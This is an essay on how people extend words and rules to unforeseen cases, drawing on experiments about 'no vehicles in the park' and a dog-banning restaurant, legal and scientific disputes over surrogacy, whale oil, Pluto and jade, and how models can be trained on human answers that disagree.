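American judges often interpret a law by its "ordinary meaning", roughly what its words would convey to ordinary people. They look for this meaning in dictionaries and, more recently, in large collections of text. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) checked whether these sources lead to the same answers that ordinary people give.

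Tobia recruited 206 people online and divided them into three groups, each of which judged the same ten things. The first group said whether each thing was a vehicle. The second used a dictionary definition of "vehicle", which began "a means of carrying or transporting something", but was told that it defined an invented word, "ailac", which kept people from relying on what they already knew about vehicles. The third saw sentences from news articles with "ailac" in place of "vehicle", and a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor".

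Most people in the group that judged vehicles directly said that bicycles, airplanes and golf carts are vehicles, so most had an answer for two of Hart's doubtful examples, although some disagreed. People who used the dictionary gave broadly similar answers. Those who used the news articles mostly rejected all three, and only half of them counted a bus as a vehicle. Tobia found similar differences with other words, and among judges and law students.

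In another experiment, 82 people rated how far they agreed that each of ten things was "a prototypical vehicle" and that it was "technically a vehicle". The share of people who had called something a vehicle correlated at 0.99 with the "technically" ratings and at 0.72 with the "prototypical" ones. Ten things are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that people read a word broadly when asked about it without context. A rule may call for a narrower reading. Tobia notes that a ban on "any and all vehicles" could reasonably include bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" gives more reason to leave them out.

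Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen had proposed the method based on collections of text. In *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), they replied that Tobia had misstated their views, but accepted that the method needed refining. Lee later joined Tobia in suggesting a combination of dictionaries, collections of text and surveys. In *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (2023), Tobia, Egbert and Lee point out that judges who all look for ordinary meaning still disagree about what it is in particular laws.

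Surveys can also compare how people apply a word with how they apply a rule containing it. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of possible vehicles. Some people chose the better example of a vehicle, some the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and some the bigger nuisance in a park. The researchers turned the choices into rankings and found that both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced judgments about violations. Rankings show in detail how far people agree about the order, but two people with the same ranking can still disagree about whether a bicycle breaks the rule at all, because their thresholds may differ.

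### A restaurant that bans dogs

In 2020, Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme de Almeida published four experiments on whether people go by a rule's text or its purpose. The experiments were in Portuguese, and most participants were Brazilian.

In their first experiment, 272 people read about a restaurant where a customer's dog had run around, jumped and barked. The owner then banned dogs to stop behavior that bothers customers. Each person judged four of eight later visits, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the visitor's companion was a dog and whether it bothered other customers. The last column of the table shows the chance that two people would give the same verdict.

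| What the customer brought | Said it broke the rule | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 97% | 6.3 | 4.9 | 94% |
| Misbehaved dog in a realistic pig costume | 96% | 5.8 | 4.7 | 92% |
| Quiet dog in a purse | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 | 82% |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Stuffed dog (taxidermy) | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 | 51% |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 61% |
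| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 | 65% |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 87% |

Both text and purpose mattered, but text mattered more. In an analysis that also controlled for how doglike the behavior was, each extra point on the "was it a dog" scale doubled the odds that someone would say the rule had been broken. Each extra point on the "bother" scale raised the odds by half.

People split almost equally over the guide dog and the stuffed dog, but apparently for different reasons. They were surer that the guide dog was a dog than they were about any other visitor, so their disagreement was about the rule. With the stuffed dog, they were also unsure whether the word "dog" applied.

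The quiet dog and the guide dog got nearly the same ratings for text and for purpose, but 90% of people thought the quiet dog broke the rule and only 48% thought the guide dog did. Text and purpose therefore can't explain the difference. People may have known that many places exempt guide dogs, or may have thought it wrong to turn away a blind customer. Either way, they were using something that wasn't in the owner's text or stated purpose.

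### Clean shoes and bleeding toes

For their second experiment, Struchiner and his colleagues wrote cases that broke a rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. The rules banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and cellphones in class. Among 200 people, the estimated chance that a participant would call a case a violation was 62% if the case broke only the text and 22% if it broke only the purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

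Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, repeated this with eight rules and a limit of eight seconds per answer. They asked 119 people whether someone had violated the rule, and another 124 whether someone had complied with it. The agreement rates in the next table are minimums calculated from the averages in the "violated" column. Actual agreement may have been higher, because some cases may have divided people less evenly than others.

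| Case under a "no shoes" rule meant to keep a house clean | Breaks | Said "violated" | Said "did not comply" | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest dirties the carpet with muddy sneakers | Text and purpose | 95% | 94% | 90% or more |
| A guest wears new sneakers and the floor stays clean | Text only | 65% | 72% | 55% or more |
| A barefoot guest's bleeding toe stains the carpet | Purpose only | 26% | 27% | 62% or more |
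| A barefoot guest keeps the carpet clean | Neither | 4% | 7% | 92% or more |

The percentages are averages for all eight rules, not just the shoe example. When a rule's text and purpose supported the same answer, people agreed with each other almost as much as they do about chairs and cucumbers. Most of the disagreement was over cases where the two conflicted.

The response times suggest that many people felt pulled between text and purpose, which counts against the explanation that some people always follow the text and others always follow the purpose. In the group asked about violations, the median answer took about 2.3 seconds when text and purpose agreed, 3.0 seconds when a case broke only the text, and 2.7 seconds when it broke only the purpose. But people who answered slowly might still give the same answer again, and the experiment didn't test this because nobody judged the same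 case twice.

### How the question and the time allowed change the answer

Struchiner and his colleagues tested less clear cases in their third experiment. In one, after a young woman causes a fatal accident, a legislature bans sending text messages while driving. Felipe then dictates a message to his phone while driving and crashes. Each person rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with one of three statements: that Felipe broke the law, that he sent a text message while driving, or that he deserved moral criticism. The averages were 3.1, 4.2 and 5.4, so people tended to blame him without thinking that he had broken the law.

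Across all 24 cases, ratings of whether someone broke the rule correlated about equally with ratings of whether the text applied (0.55) and of whether the person was to blame (0.61). Since 175 people each judged four cases and answered only one of the three questions, each question got about ten answers per case. People disagreed widely on some cases. For one about littering, the standard deviation was 2.9, close to what an even split between answers of 1 and 7 would give. But everyone gave the highest rating to a case about a speed limit, so not all the cases were doubtful.

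Blame had counted for as much as text in this experiment, although text had counted for more than purpose in the first two. The fourth experiment tested whether the other questions on the page had made the difference. Some of its 364 participants rated only whether someone broke the rule, while others also judged whether the text applied, whether the person was to blame, or both. These are the average ratings:

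| Did people also judge blame? | Case broke only the text | Case broke only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Yes | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Participants put a rule's text ahead of its purpose only when they could also say whether the person was to blame. The researchers suggest that people avoid repeating themselves, so once they have expressed blame separately, they take the question about the rule to be about something other than blame. The researchers also consider the possibility that people's concept of a rule is purely textual, and that judging blame separately keeps their moral views from interfering with it.

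Neither explanation fully accounts for Engelmann and colleagues' results. Their participants answered only one question per case, with no chance to express blame, and still gave the rule's text much more weight than its purpose. But they saw all four kinds of case under each rule, while people in the fourth experiment saw only one kind. Comparing clean sneakers with a bleeding toe may draw attention to the wording, much as a separate question about blame may.

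People who seem to be following a rule's purpose may be following their own moral judgment. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues gave 127 law students in Ireland rules with either good or bad purposes. In one story, a family forbids touching anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to preserve its "racial purity". The students rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. Acting against the rule's purpose raised the rating by 2.0 points when the purpose was good, but by only 0.35 points when it was bad, a difference that could have been chance. Students trying to carry out the rule maker's intentions would have treated both purposes alike.

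In further experiments, Flanagan and colleagues found that people followed the text of a rule more closely when they had time to reflect than when they were under time pressure. A police officer might therefore apply a rule differently when deciding quickly than when writing a report that evening. Reflection shifted people's judgments in a common direction here, unlike in the dire wolf debate, but these rules had a fixed wording to guide them.

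### Thousands of players and one park

David Turner made a web game, *No Vehicles in the Park*, in which players read the rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then decide whether various things break it. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, analyzed the answers of 36,902 players, most of them readers of Hacker News, a technology forum. They gave 9,432 different sets of answers. The most common set came from 11.7% of players, and the next two from 8.5% and 6.5%. The second and third sets differed only on whether the rule is broken by a memorial that includes a broken-down tank from the Second World War, a case similar to Fuller's truck.

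Luu concludes that people can't agree even about a simple rule, but a result like Luu's is possible even if nine in ten players agree about each case. Two players have the same set of answers only if they agree on every question, so small disagreements add up. If each player independently gives the majority's answer to each question with probability p, the share of players who give the majority's answer to all n questions is pⁿ. With 27 questions and 92% agreement on each, that is 0.92²⁷, or about 10%.

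The exact number of questions makes little difference. There must be at least 14, because 13 yes-or-no questions allow only 8,192 different sets of answers. If the most common set consists of the majority's answers, agreement per question would have to be about 86% with 14 questions, 90% with 20 and 92% with 27 to give Luu's 11.7%.

These figures are based on the assumption that every question splits players evenly, which is unlikely. If three questions split players evenly and everyone agreed on the rest, about 12.5% of players would still give the most common set of answers. The real game is somewhere between these two cases. The large number of different sets shows that at least 14 questions caused some disagreement. But one player reported that the game's graph of answers to each question formed a smooth curve with no sharp drop, so some questions evidently divided people much more than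 others.

Luu also calculates that the average player agrees with only about 0.01% of the others. This comes from dividing players by sets, which gives 3.9 players per set, or 0.01% of 36,902. The calculation gives a set that one person chose as much weight as the set that more than 4,000 people chose. For two players picked at random, the three most common sets alone give a chance of matching of

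0.117² + 0.085² + 0.065² ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%, more than 200 times Luu's figure. That is still low, and Luu's median player shares a full set of answers with only 0.16% of players.

A low rate of matching sets of answers is weak evidence that players hold different views, because even one person might not match their own earlier answers. The Chicago students who sorted everyday items into categories repeated 90% of their answers after a few weeks. A player with a 90% chance of repeating each of 27 answers, independently of the others, would reproduce the whole set only about 6% of the time.

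Players, like the people who compared penguins with chickens and whales, seem to expect more agreement than there is. One Hacker News reader called every answer "crystal-clear", and many others endorsed the comment, but according to Luu, 11.7% of players chose that reader's position. For someone who has to rule on one object at a time, agreement on each question matters more than the number of matching sets of answers. Getting everyone to accept a whole policy is much harder.

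### When people have to match each other

Players of the web game gain nothing by agreeing, whereas people who live under a rule often benefit from agreement because they need to know how others will apply the rule. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) tested whether this need makes people follow a rule's text more closely.

The research involved 5,794 people. In a survey covering 15 countries, people generally put a rule's letter ahead of its spirit. This preference varied considerably in strength between countries, because moral views of an act affected judgments more in some places than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral views aside, and so kept closer to the text. In a separate game, two players had an incentive to give matching answers but could not communicate, which made them follow the literal meaning more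 closely.

Hannikainen's explanation is that literal meaning provides a focal point, an answer that people can expect others to choose without discussing it. Suppose that 65% of people think that clean new sneakers break the "no shoes" rule, as in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment. Two people who each give their own opinion will agree about 55% of the time. But if both know how opinion divides and want to give the same answer, each does best to say that the sneakers break the rule, whatever they privately think. They will then always agree, though neither has changed their mind. This agreement reflects what people expect of one another, and it could disappear when they no longer need to match.

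A text helps people coordinate only if they agree on what its words cover. Two strangers could probably agree that the guide dog broke the rule, since nearly everyone accepts that a guide dog is a dog. They would have less basis for agreeing about the stuffed dog and would need another focal point, such as an earlier decision about a similar case.

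## How courts, sciences and languages settled unforeseen cases

Courts and scientific bodies usually have to rule on the unforeseen cases that come before them and give reasons. Those reasons are evidence of whether they found the answer in existing use or decided it themselves. If they found it, they should be able to point to past usage or facts that favor one answer, and another group with the same information should reach the same result.

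### Two women with proof of motherhood

In September 1990 Anna Johnson gave birth to a boy who was not genetically related to her. The embryo came from Crispina Calvert's egg and her husband Mark's sperm. Crispina had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. Johnson had signed a contract to carry the child for $10,000 and give up any parental rights, but she and the Calverts fell out during the pregnancy and sued each other.

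In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to decide which of two women was a boy's "natural mother". The relevant law was passed in 1975, when surrogacy was almost unknown, to give children the same rights whether or not their parents were married. It let a woman establish motherhood by proving that she had given birth. It also applied the rules about fathers to mothers as far as practicable, so a woman could use blood tests, as a man could. Johnson had given birth to the boy, and blood tests showed that Calvert was his genetic mother. The majority found no clear preference in the law for either kind of proof, and wrote that the section on motherhood did not purport to answer the question.

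The majority broke the tie in favor of Calvert because she was the one who had intended to bring about the birth of a child to raise as her own. The majority reasoned that the child would not exist if the Calverts had not acted on their intention, and that Johnson would never have carried him if she had said at the start that she meant to be his mother. Justice Joyce Kennard replied in dissent that the child would not exist without Johnson either. She found nothing about intent in the law, and would have asked which ruling was best for the child.

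The next table applies four possible rules to this case and to egg donation, where the woman who gives birth intends to raise the child. The last rule comes from a 1988 model law, which California had not adopted.

| Rule | Mother in the Calvert case | Mother after egg donation |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the egg | Calvert | The donor |
| Who gave birth | Johnson | The woman who gave birth |
| Who intended to raise the child | Calvert | The woman who gave birth |
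| Who gave birth, unless a court approved a surrogacy agreement beforehand | Johnson | The woman who gave birth |

The two lower courts had also ruled for Calvert, but their reason was her genetic link to the boy. All three courts agreed about this child, but their rules give different answers in the next kind of case. For most of history no one had a reason to choose between these rules, because the woman who gave birth had always supplied the egg.

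The court had a tie to break only because it allowed a child just one natural mother. The American Civil Liberties Union had proposed recognizing both women. At the hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), Justice Edward Panelli asked whether a genetic parent and a gestational parent made a "traditional family unit". His majority opinion rejected the proposal because a second mother would diminish Calvert's role. This reason concerns families and doesn't depend on how anyone had used the word "mother". In 2005, in *K.M. v. E.G.*, the same court accepted two mothers when one woman had supplied the eggs and her partner had given birth.

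The California Court of Appeal's *In re Marriage of Moschetta* (1994) described intent in the 1993 ruling as a tie-breaker, needed because the law gave the two women equal claims, rather than as a discovery about motherhood. In everyday speech, people didn't simply adopt the 1993 answer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Surrogacy's Perils* noted that they were distinguishing "birth mothers" from "legal mothers" and speaking of a "gestational host". These terms let speakers describe such a family without settling who the mother is.

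### Whale oil in New York

In 1818, a New York lawsuit raised a new question about how a law applied to whales, which were already familiar animals. The state required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold there. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* recounts that Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil that nobody had inspected. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty of $25 a barrel, and Judd answered that whale oil was not fish oil.

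Judd's chief witness was Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, who testified that a whale is "no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers did not need to refute the anatomy. Lateral Magazine's *When Whales Were Fish* quotes one of them telling the jury to interpret the law by "common and popular usage" instead of the opinions of naturalists. Burnett (2009), a historian who wrote a book about the trial, identifies four groups whose knowledge of whales seemed relevant: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and traders. Each group had a plausible account of what a whale was that suited its own work.

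The judge told the jurors to find for Judd if either whales were not fish or whale oil was not fish oil. They took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

The philosopher Mark Sainsbury finds this puzzling. Either "fish" meant in 1818 what it means now, and a whole community was wrong about its own word, or it meant something else, and people today only seem to disagree with the jury. Phillips answers in *Cetacean semantics* that the trial was about what the legislators meant by "fish oil". Merchants never sold whale oil under that name, and one of them thought whale oil and fish oil were as different as molasses and sugar. The jury was wrong if the legislators used the words as merchants did, but right if they used them as the public did, because most people called whales fish.

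Phillips argues that each group's usage already determined an answer, and that the open question was whose usage counted. Whales were fish in ordinary speech, but the jurors had to decide that ordinary speech was what mattered. They may not have reasoned this way, since Phillips thinks local political prejudice was the most likely motive for the verdict.

The legislature soon limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge still refused Judd a new trial, because he reasoned that the legislators would not have needed to change the law unless it had covered whale oil.

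Usage took much longer to change. In 1820 Mitchill was still arguing that whales are not fish, in a letter about a dead whale on public display (reprinted in Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?*, 2018). He thought the whale's cow-like eyelids and the arm bones inside its fins were enough to settle the question forever. Yet the US tariff of 1897, quoted by the Second Circuit (1902), a federal appeals court, still taxed "seal, herring, whale, and other fish oil".

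In *On Whales and Fish* (2020), Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña compare "fish" with two other words to explain why the verdict now looks like a mistake. Doctors once pronounced people dead who could have been revived, and everyone now agrees that they were wrong, even though their use of "dead" was normal at the time. In 1893, the US Supreme Court let customs officers tax tomatoes as vegetables. Few people object to that ruling, even though tomatoes are botanically fruits, because cooks and shoppers still use "fruit" and "vegetable" as they did then. In 1818 "fish" was like "fruit", with separate uses that coexisted. It has since become more like "dead", so people judge the jury by the one use that survives.

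Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña credit this change partly to the success of Carl Linnaeus's classification by anatomy, partly to lobbying by oil merchants, and partly to later films and campaigns that made people unwilling to think of whales as a commodity. Science alone would not have settled the matter, since biologists no longer regard fish as a proper group. Fish share an ancestor with all land vertebrates, so a group that included all of that ancestor's descendants would also include whales and humans.

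### Twelve planets, then eight

Astronomers had argued since the late 1990s about whether Pluto was a planet. The question became urgent when Mike Brown's team at Caltech found another object about as big as Pluto, now called Eris. According to *Pluto Demoted*, a 2006 news report, one committee of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) spent a year on a definition without producing one. A second committee published a draft on August 16, 2006. Schilling reports in *Planets and Dwarf Planets* that the draft would have counted Pluto, Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon as planets, for a total of twelve.

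Eight days later, at a meeting in Prague, the IAU's members adopted a different definition. A planet in the Solar System must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the new definition left eight planets.

Astronomers learned nothing about Pluto in those eight days that could have changed the count, but they did have reasons for the third condition. Their predecessors had called Ceres a planet after its discovery in 1801, then stopped as they found more and more bodies in similar orbits, so there was a precedent for removing Pluto. But there was a case for going by roundness, which depends on the object itself and not on what is near it. Past usage did not clearly support either side, because it included Pluto,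 which the new definition left out, and excluded Ceres and Charon, which the draft would have let in.

The members also rejected a proposal to call the eight "classical planets", which would have left room for dwarf planets to be planets of another sort. It got only 91 votes. The IAU gives these counts for two other proposals:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto is a dwarf planet and the prototype of a new category | 237 | 157 | 17 |
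| The new category will be called "plutonian objects" | 183 | 186 | – |

The first vote divided 60 to 40, excluding abstentions, and the second failed by three votes. A slightly different group of astronomers could have reversed the second result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the voters were reporting an answer the concept already contained.

Usage has mostly followed the vote, and schools now teach that there are eight planets. But two months after the vote, the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), an American professional body, told teachers that planetary scientists did not all agree with the decision, and that some were protesting how the resolutions had been drafted and put to the vote. Some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet in their own work. Brown, whose own discovery was also denied planet status, called the decision a good one scientifically.

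The definition left further cases open. In a footnote to the resolution, the IAU (2006) promised a process for classifying borderline objects, since "nearly round" has no exact limit. The definition did not cover planets of other stars.

### A second kind of jade

The history of jade closely resembles Putnam's story about water and XYZ. Chinese carvers had long worked nephrite, which they called *yu*, translated into English as "jade". Later they got large supplies of jadeite, another attractive green stone that resembles nephrite but has a different chemical composition.

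The philosopher Joseph LaPorte uses this case in his book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* to challenge the idea that scientists simply discover what everyday words for natural kinds have always applied to. According to a review in *Metapsychology*, he argues that if Putnam were right, the Chinese should have refused to call the new stone jade, but after a period of debate and uncertainty they did call it jade. LaPorte thinks they could have accepted or refused the name without error, because either choice would have made a loose word more precise.

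Other gems show that people don't consistently follow composition when they extend a name, so chemistry alone could not have predicted which stones would share one. Jewelers first used "topaz" for a yellow stone, then extended the name to blue stones of the same mineral. But they don't call a blue sapphire a ruby, even though both are the mineral corundum.

*Broken Bangle*, by Liu, Hughes and colleagues, reports that the Chinese already had a separate name, *fei cui*, for the second stone called jade when the French mineralogist Alexis Damour named it "jadeite" in the nineteenth century. People who call jadeite a kind of jade in one conversation and *fei cui* in another may just be using a broad word and a narrow one, so it isn't clear that they have decided it is the same stuff as nephrite.

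European names for jade started with jadeite. In the sixteenth century, a Spanish doctor wrote about a green stone from Central America, a jadeite, that he believed could treat kidney disease. Damour later called the Chinese stone "nephrite", after the Greek word for kidney, because he wrongly thought it was the same material as the Central American stone. Europeans had therefore put both minerals under one name partly by accident, before anyone could consider whether they belonged together.

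This gives Putnam a reply, at least for European languages. The samples of "jade" included both nephrite and jadeite, and he allowed that a word with mixed samples could apply to things because of their surface features. The reply doesn't work for *yu* if its samples were all nephrite when jadeite arrived.

Chemical analysis did not force speakers of either language to give up the broad word. *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, another review of LaPorte's book, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts this with the case of whales. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but did not ask anyone to stop calling both minerals jade. On this view, whether everyday words follow science depends on which changes experts push for.

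### The same containers in three languages

Each of these disputes happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with different people. Languages come closer to a repeated experiment, because speakers of different languages have separately had to name many of the same things.

In *Knowing Versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues asked speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers, mostly for food, drink or household products, and to sort them into piles by similarity. The three groups sorted the containers in much the same way but differed greatly in which ones they called by the same name.

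| Language | Names in use | Containers under the commonest name | Chance that two containers share a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 19 ("jar") | 23% |
| Spanish | 15 | 28 (*frasco*) | 24% |
| Chinese | 5 | 40 (*ping*) | 48% |

The figures count each container under the name that most speakers of a language gave it. The last column is calculated from the number of containers under each name. A Chinese speaker would use one word for many things that an English speaker divides into jars and bottles, although the two would largely agree about which of them are alike. Shared judgments of similarity therefore don't guarantee shared extensions. Some of the differences may come from the products sold in each country or from what manufacturers printed on the labels.

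Another cause may be the order in which things turned up. People often give a new object the name of the most similar object that already has one. The next object may then get the same name because it resembles the second, even if it is less like the first. Through this process, which linguists call chaining, a word can come to cover things that have little in common with those it first named.

The order in which new cases arise can affect what people call them. Suppose containers differ only in neck width, on a scale from 0 to 10, and people already call the one at 0 a "bottle" and the one at 10 a "jar". Two new containers, with widths of 4 and 6, will come on the market, and people give each the name of the nearest container that already has one.

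- If the container at 4 comes first, it is closer to the bottle, so people call it a bottle. The container at 6 is now only 2 away from a bottle and 4 away from a jar, so it becomes a bottle too.
- If the container at 6 comes first, it is closer to the jar and becomes a jar. The container at 4 is then 2 away from a jar and 4 away from a bottle, so people call both of them jars.

Two towns could see the containers in opposite orders and end up with opposite names for both, even if all their inhabitants measured similarity alike and followed the same rule. Within each town, everyone would agree and would give the same answers a month later. Unlike Wilson's druids, nobody would have conflicting beliefs about what the word requires. The order would not matter if people compared each new container only with the original bottle and jar, since they would then always call the one at 4 a bottle and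 the one at 6 a jar.

In *Historical Semantic Chaining and Efficient Communication* (2016), Yang Xu, Terry Regier and Malt report signs of chaining in the container names of all three languages. They also found that the names still let a listener form a fairly accurate idea of which object a speaker meant, without requiring a large vocabulary. The names might have been less useful if chaining had led a word to cover a long string of unlike things. Chains therefore seem to stay short enough for the words to remain informative, which limits how far a name can spread because of the order in which new objects happened to appear.

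Present-day names are only indirect evidence of how words spread in the past. For *Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Senses* (2018), Christian Ramiro, Mahesh Srinivasan, Malt and Xu took English words with several senses from a historical dictionary that dates senses over about a thousand years. They compared rules for predicting the order in which the senses appeared. The best rule overall attached each new sense to the closest existing one.

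If word meanings usually grow that way, someone who knows what a word covers today and what people find similar has a fair chance of predicting its next extension. Predicting the tenth extension is much harder, because it depends on the nine before it and on what people invent or discover in between.

### Cases that nobody had to settle

Disputes reach a court or a vote because they are hard, or because someone has money at stake. Judd, for example, deliberately refused to pay, and the whale oil trade was large enough to make refusing worthwhile. Philosophers, historians and lawyers also chose to write about the four historical cases mostly because people disagreed about them.

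When people extend a concept to a new case easily, they leave almost no record of doing so. Astronomers called Neptune a planet when they found it in 1846, without needing a vote. When doctors first used in vitro fertilization to conceive children, they returned the embryos to the women who had supplied the eggs, and no judge had to decide who the mothers were. Both cases were new in some respect, but every rule that people might have used gave the same answer.

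A made-up example shows how much court records could exaggerate disagreement over new cases. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 new cases divide people, and that one in ten of those reaches a court. Suppose also that a stubborn litigant brings one of the other 99,900. The court's records would then contain 11 cases, ten of them contested, even though 99.9% of new cases didn't divide people. Real court records can't show the true proportion, because no one counts the cases that never reach court.

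The records also miss disagreements too small to be worth a lawsuit. For example, a disagreement over whether bookends are furniture would normally leave a record only if a tax or contract depended on the answer.

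## What a learned model could be asked to match

Anyone who trains a model on human judgments has to decide what counts as a right answer when people disagree. The model could match the answer most people give, the proportions in which they give each answer, the answers of one particular person, or the verdict people would reach after discussion or through a procedure they accept. The choice matters for the dire wolf pups, but hardly matters for a clear case, such as whether a trout is a fish.

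### Scoring a 60–40 case

Suppose again that a group splits 60 to 40 on whether the pups are dire wolves. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of the group's answers. One that answers yes at random 60% of the time matches only 52%, which is also how often two people in the group agree. A model that varies its answers as people do therefore scores lower when matches are counted.

Log loss works differently. The model states a probability *q* that a person will say yes, and its loss is −ln *q* if the person does and −ln(1 − *q*) if not. For the whole group the average loss is

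−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* is 0.6.

| Stated probability of yes | Matches, if the model gives the likelier answer | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 1.85 |

A model can also assign a probability of 0.6 because it lacks information. If everyone says yes to six of ten cases and no to the other four, a model that can't tell the cases apart gets its lowest log loss, again 0.67, by assigning 0.6 to each. Only answers from several people about the same case can show whether the 0.6 reflects disagreement or the model's lack of information.

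### The majority's answer

Matching the majority requires enough answers per case to identify the majority view. If five people from the 60–40 group vote, there is about a 32% chance that most of them will say no. With 100 people, the chance that yes fails to get a majority is below 3%.

Many older datasets relied on about five votes per item. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each of 4,645 items from three existing tests of language understanding. In two of the tests, annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. ChaosNLI includes only items from these two tests on which three of the original five annotators had agreed. With 100 new votes, the majority's answer changed for 25% of the items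 from one test and 32% from the other. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators called this definitely correct, but 93 of the next 100 chose "neither".

Treating the majority's answer as the truth assumes that everyone else made a mistake, or that whoever uses the model needs only the most common answer. Neither assumption helps when people are evenly split. Another item describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and asks whether the person is "falling to safety". Fifty people said yes and 50 said "neither", so there was no majority to match. Nie and colleagues found that the models of the time were almost perfect on items people agreed about and barely better than guessing on the items they disagreed about most. Part of that failure was due to the majority labels, since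 another hundred annotators could have reversed the majority on the closest items.

### The proportions

A model that has to match proportions needs training data with many answers to each case, and for years hardly any dataset had them. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people sort small, low-resolution photographs into ten categories, such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments of 10,000 images, or about 51 per image.

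The researchers trained eight types of image classifier on the proportions, and again on a single label per image. Using the proportions raised accuracy slightly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on new images of the same sort and from 49.4% to 51.4% on more distant images, such as zebras that the answer key counted as horses. On the distant images, log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, improved more, falling from 2.9 to 1.8. However, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of the photographs have an uncertainty score below 0.1, so a single label describes them well.

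After ChaosNLI, researchers made predicting the proportion of people who choose each label a task in its own right. One method in *Distributed NLI*, by Zhou, Nie and Bansal, runs a model many times with random parts switched off and pools the results. It did fairly well without using any human proportions, and adjusting a model's probabilities with some real proportions improved the predictions further.

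Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on ChaosNLI, on ratings of politeness and on the harder images from CIFAR-10H. Training on proportions raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no clear difference to accuracy on the other two. It also brought the models' probabilities closer to the proportions in people's answers. The gap, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly, shrank by 32% for the images, 16% for politeness and 13% for ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average for all three, but their results average about 20%. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, so even the models trained on proportions were poor at picking out the items people disagree about.

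The developer can also train the model on single answers instead of proportions, drawing a new answer for each case on each pass through the data, so the 60–40 case is labelled "yes" on about six passes in ten. The average loss is then the same as if the label had been "60% yes" every time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved this in *Same Target, Different Basins* and tested it on CIFAR-10H. With all the human answers available, log loss was 0.505 for drawn answers, 0.510 for proportions and 0.728 for majority labels. With only five answers per image, the loss was lower for drawn answers than for proportions (0.560 against 0.586), and both were lower than the loss for majority labels based on all the answers.

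Most projects don't have even five answers to each of thousands of cases. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that fine-tuning a model to predict disagreement takes thousands of items with repeated human labels. A cheaper method is to have a language model estimate the proportion of people who would give each answer. But according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), recent studies find that these estimates match human disagreement only partly, and that the match varies by model.

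Even good data give the proportions only for particular people answering a particular question. Verdicts on the catoblepas changed with the order of the statements, and Tsimane' adults extended names differently from American adults. ChaosNLI annotators were instructed to choose the best category when they felt uncertain, so an even split there may include many people who would rather not have chosen. "The proportion of people who would call the pups dire wolves" therefore means little unless we specify the people and the question.

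### One person's answers

A model can predict the proportions perfectly without showing whether people have fixed views, in which case a model fitted to each person could match 100% of answers, or answer at random, in which case it could match only 60%. For 1,000 people who split 60 to 40, asking everyone twice would on average give these results:

| Group | Yes both times | No both times | Changed their answer |
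|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed views | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Leans, with lapses | 510 | 310 | 180 |
| Random answers | 360 | 160 | 480 |

Fifty people are enough to tell the fixed group from the random one, since about 24 of the 50 would change their answers in the random group and none would in the fixed group. It is harder to stop people from repeating answers they remember. Researchers usually mix the repeated items with others and wait before repeating them. Some also include items with an obvious answer, such as the pairs of identical responses in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, to catch raters who aren't paying attention.

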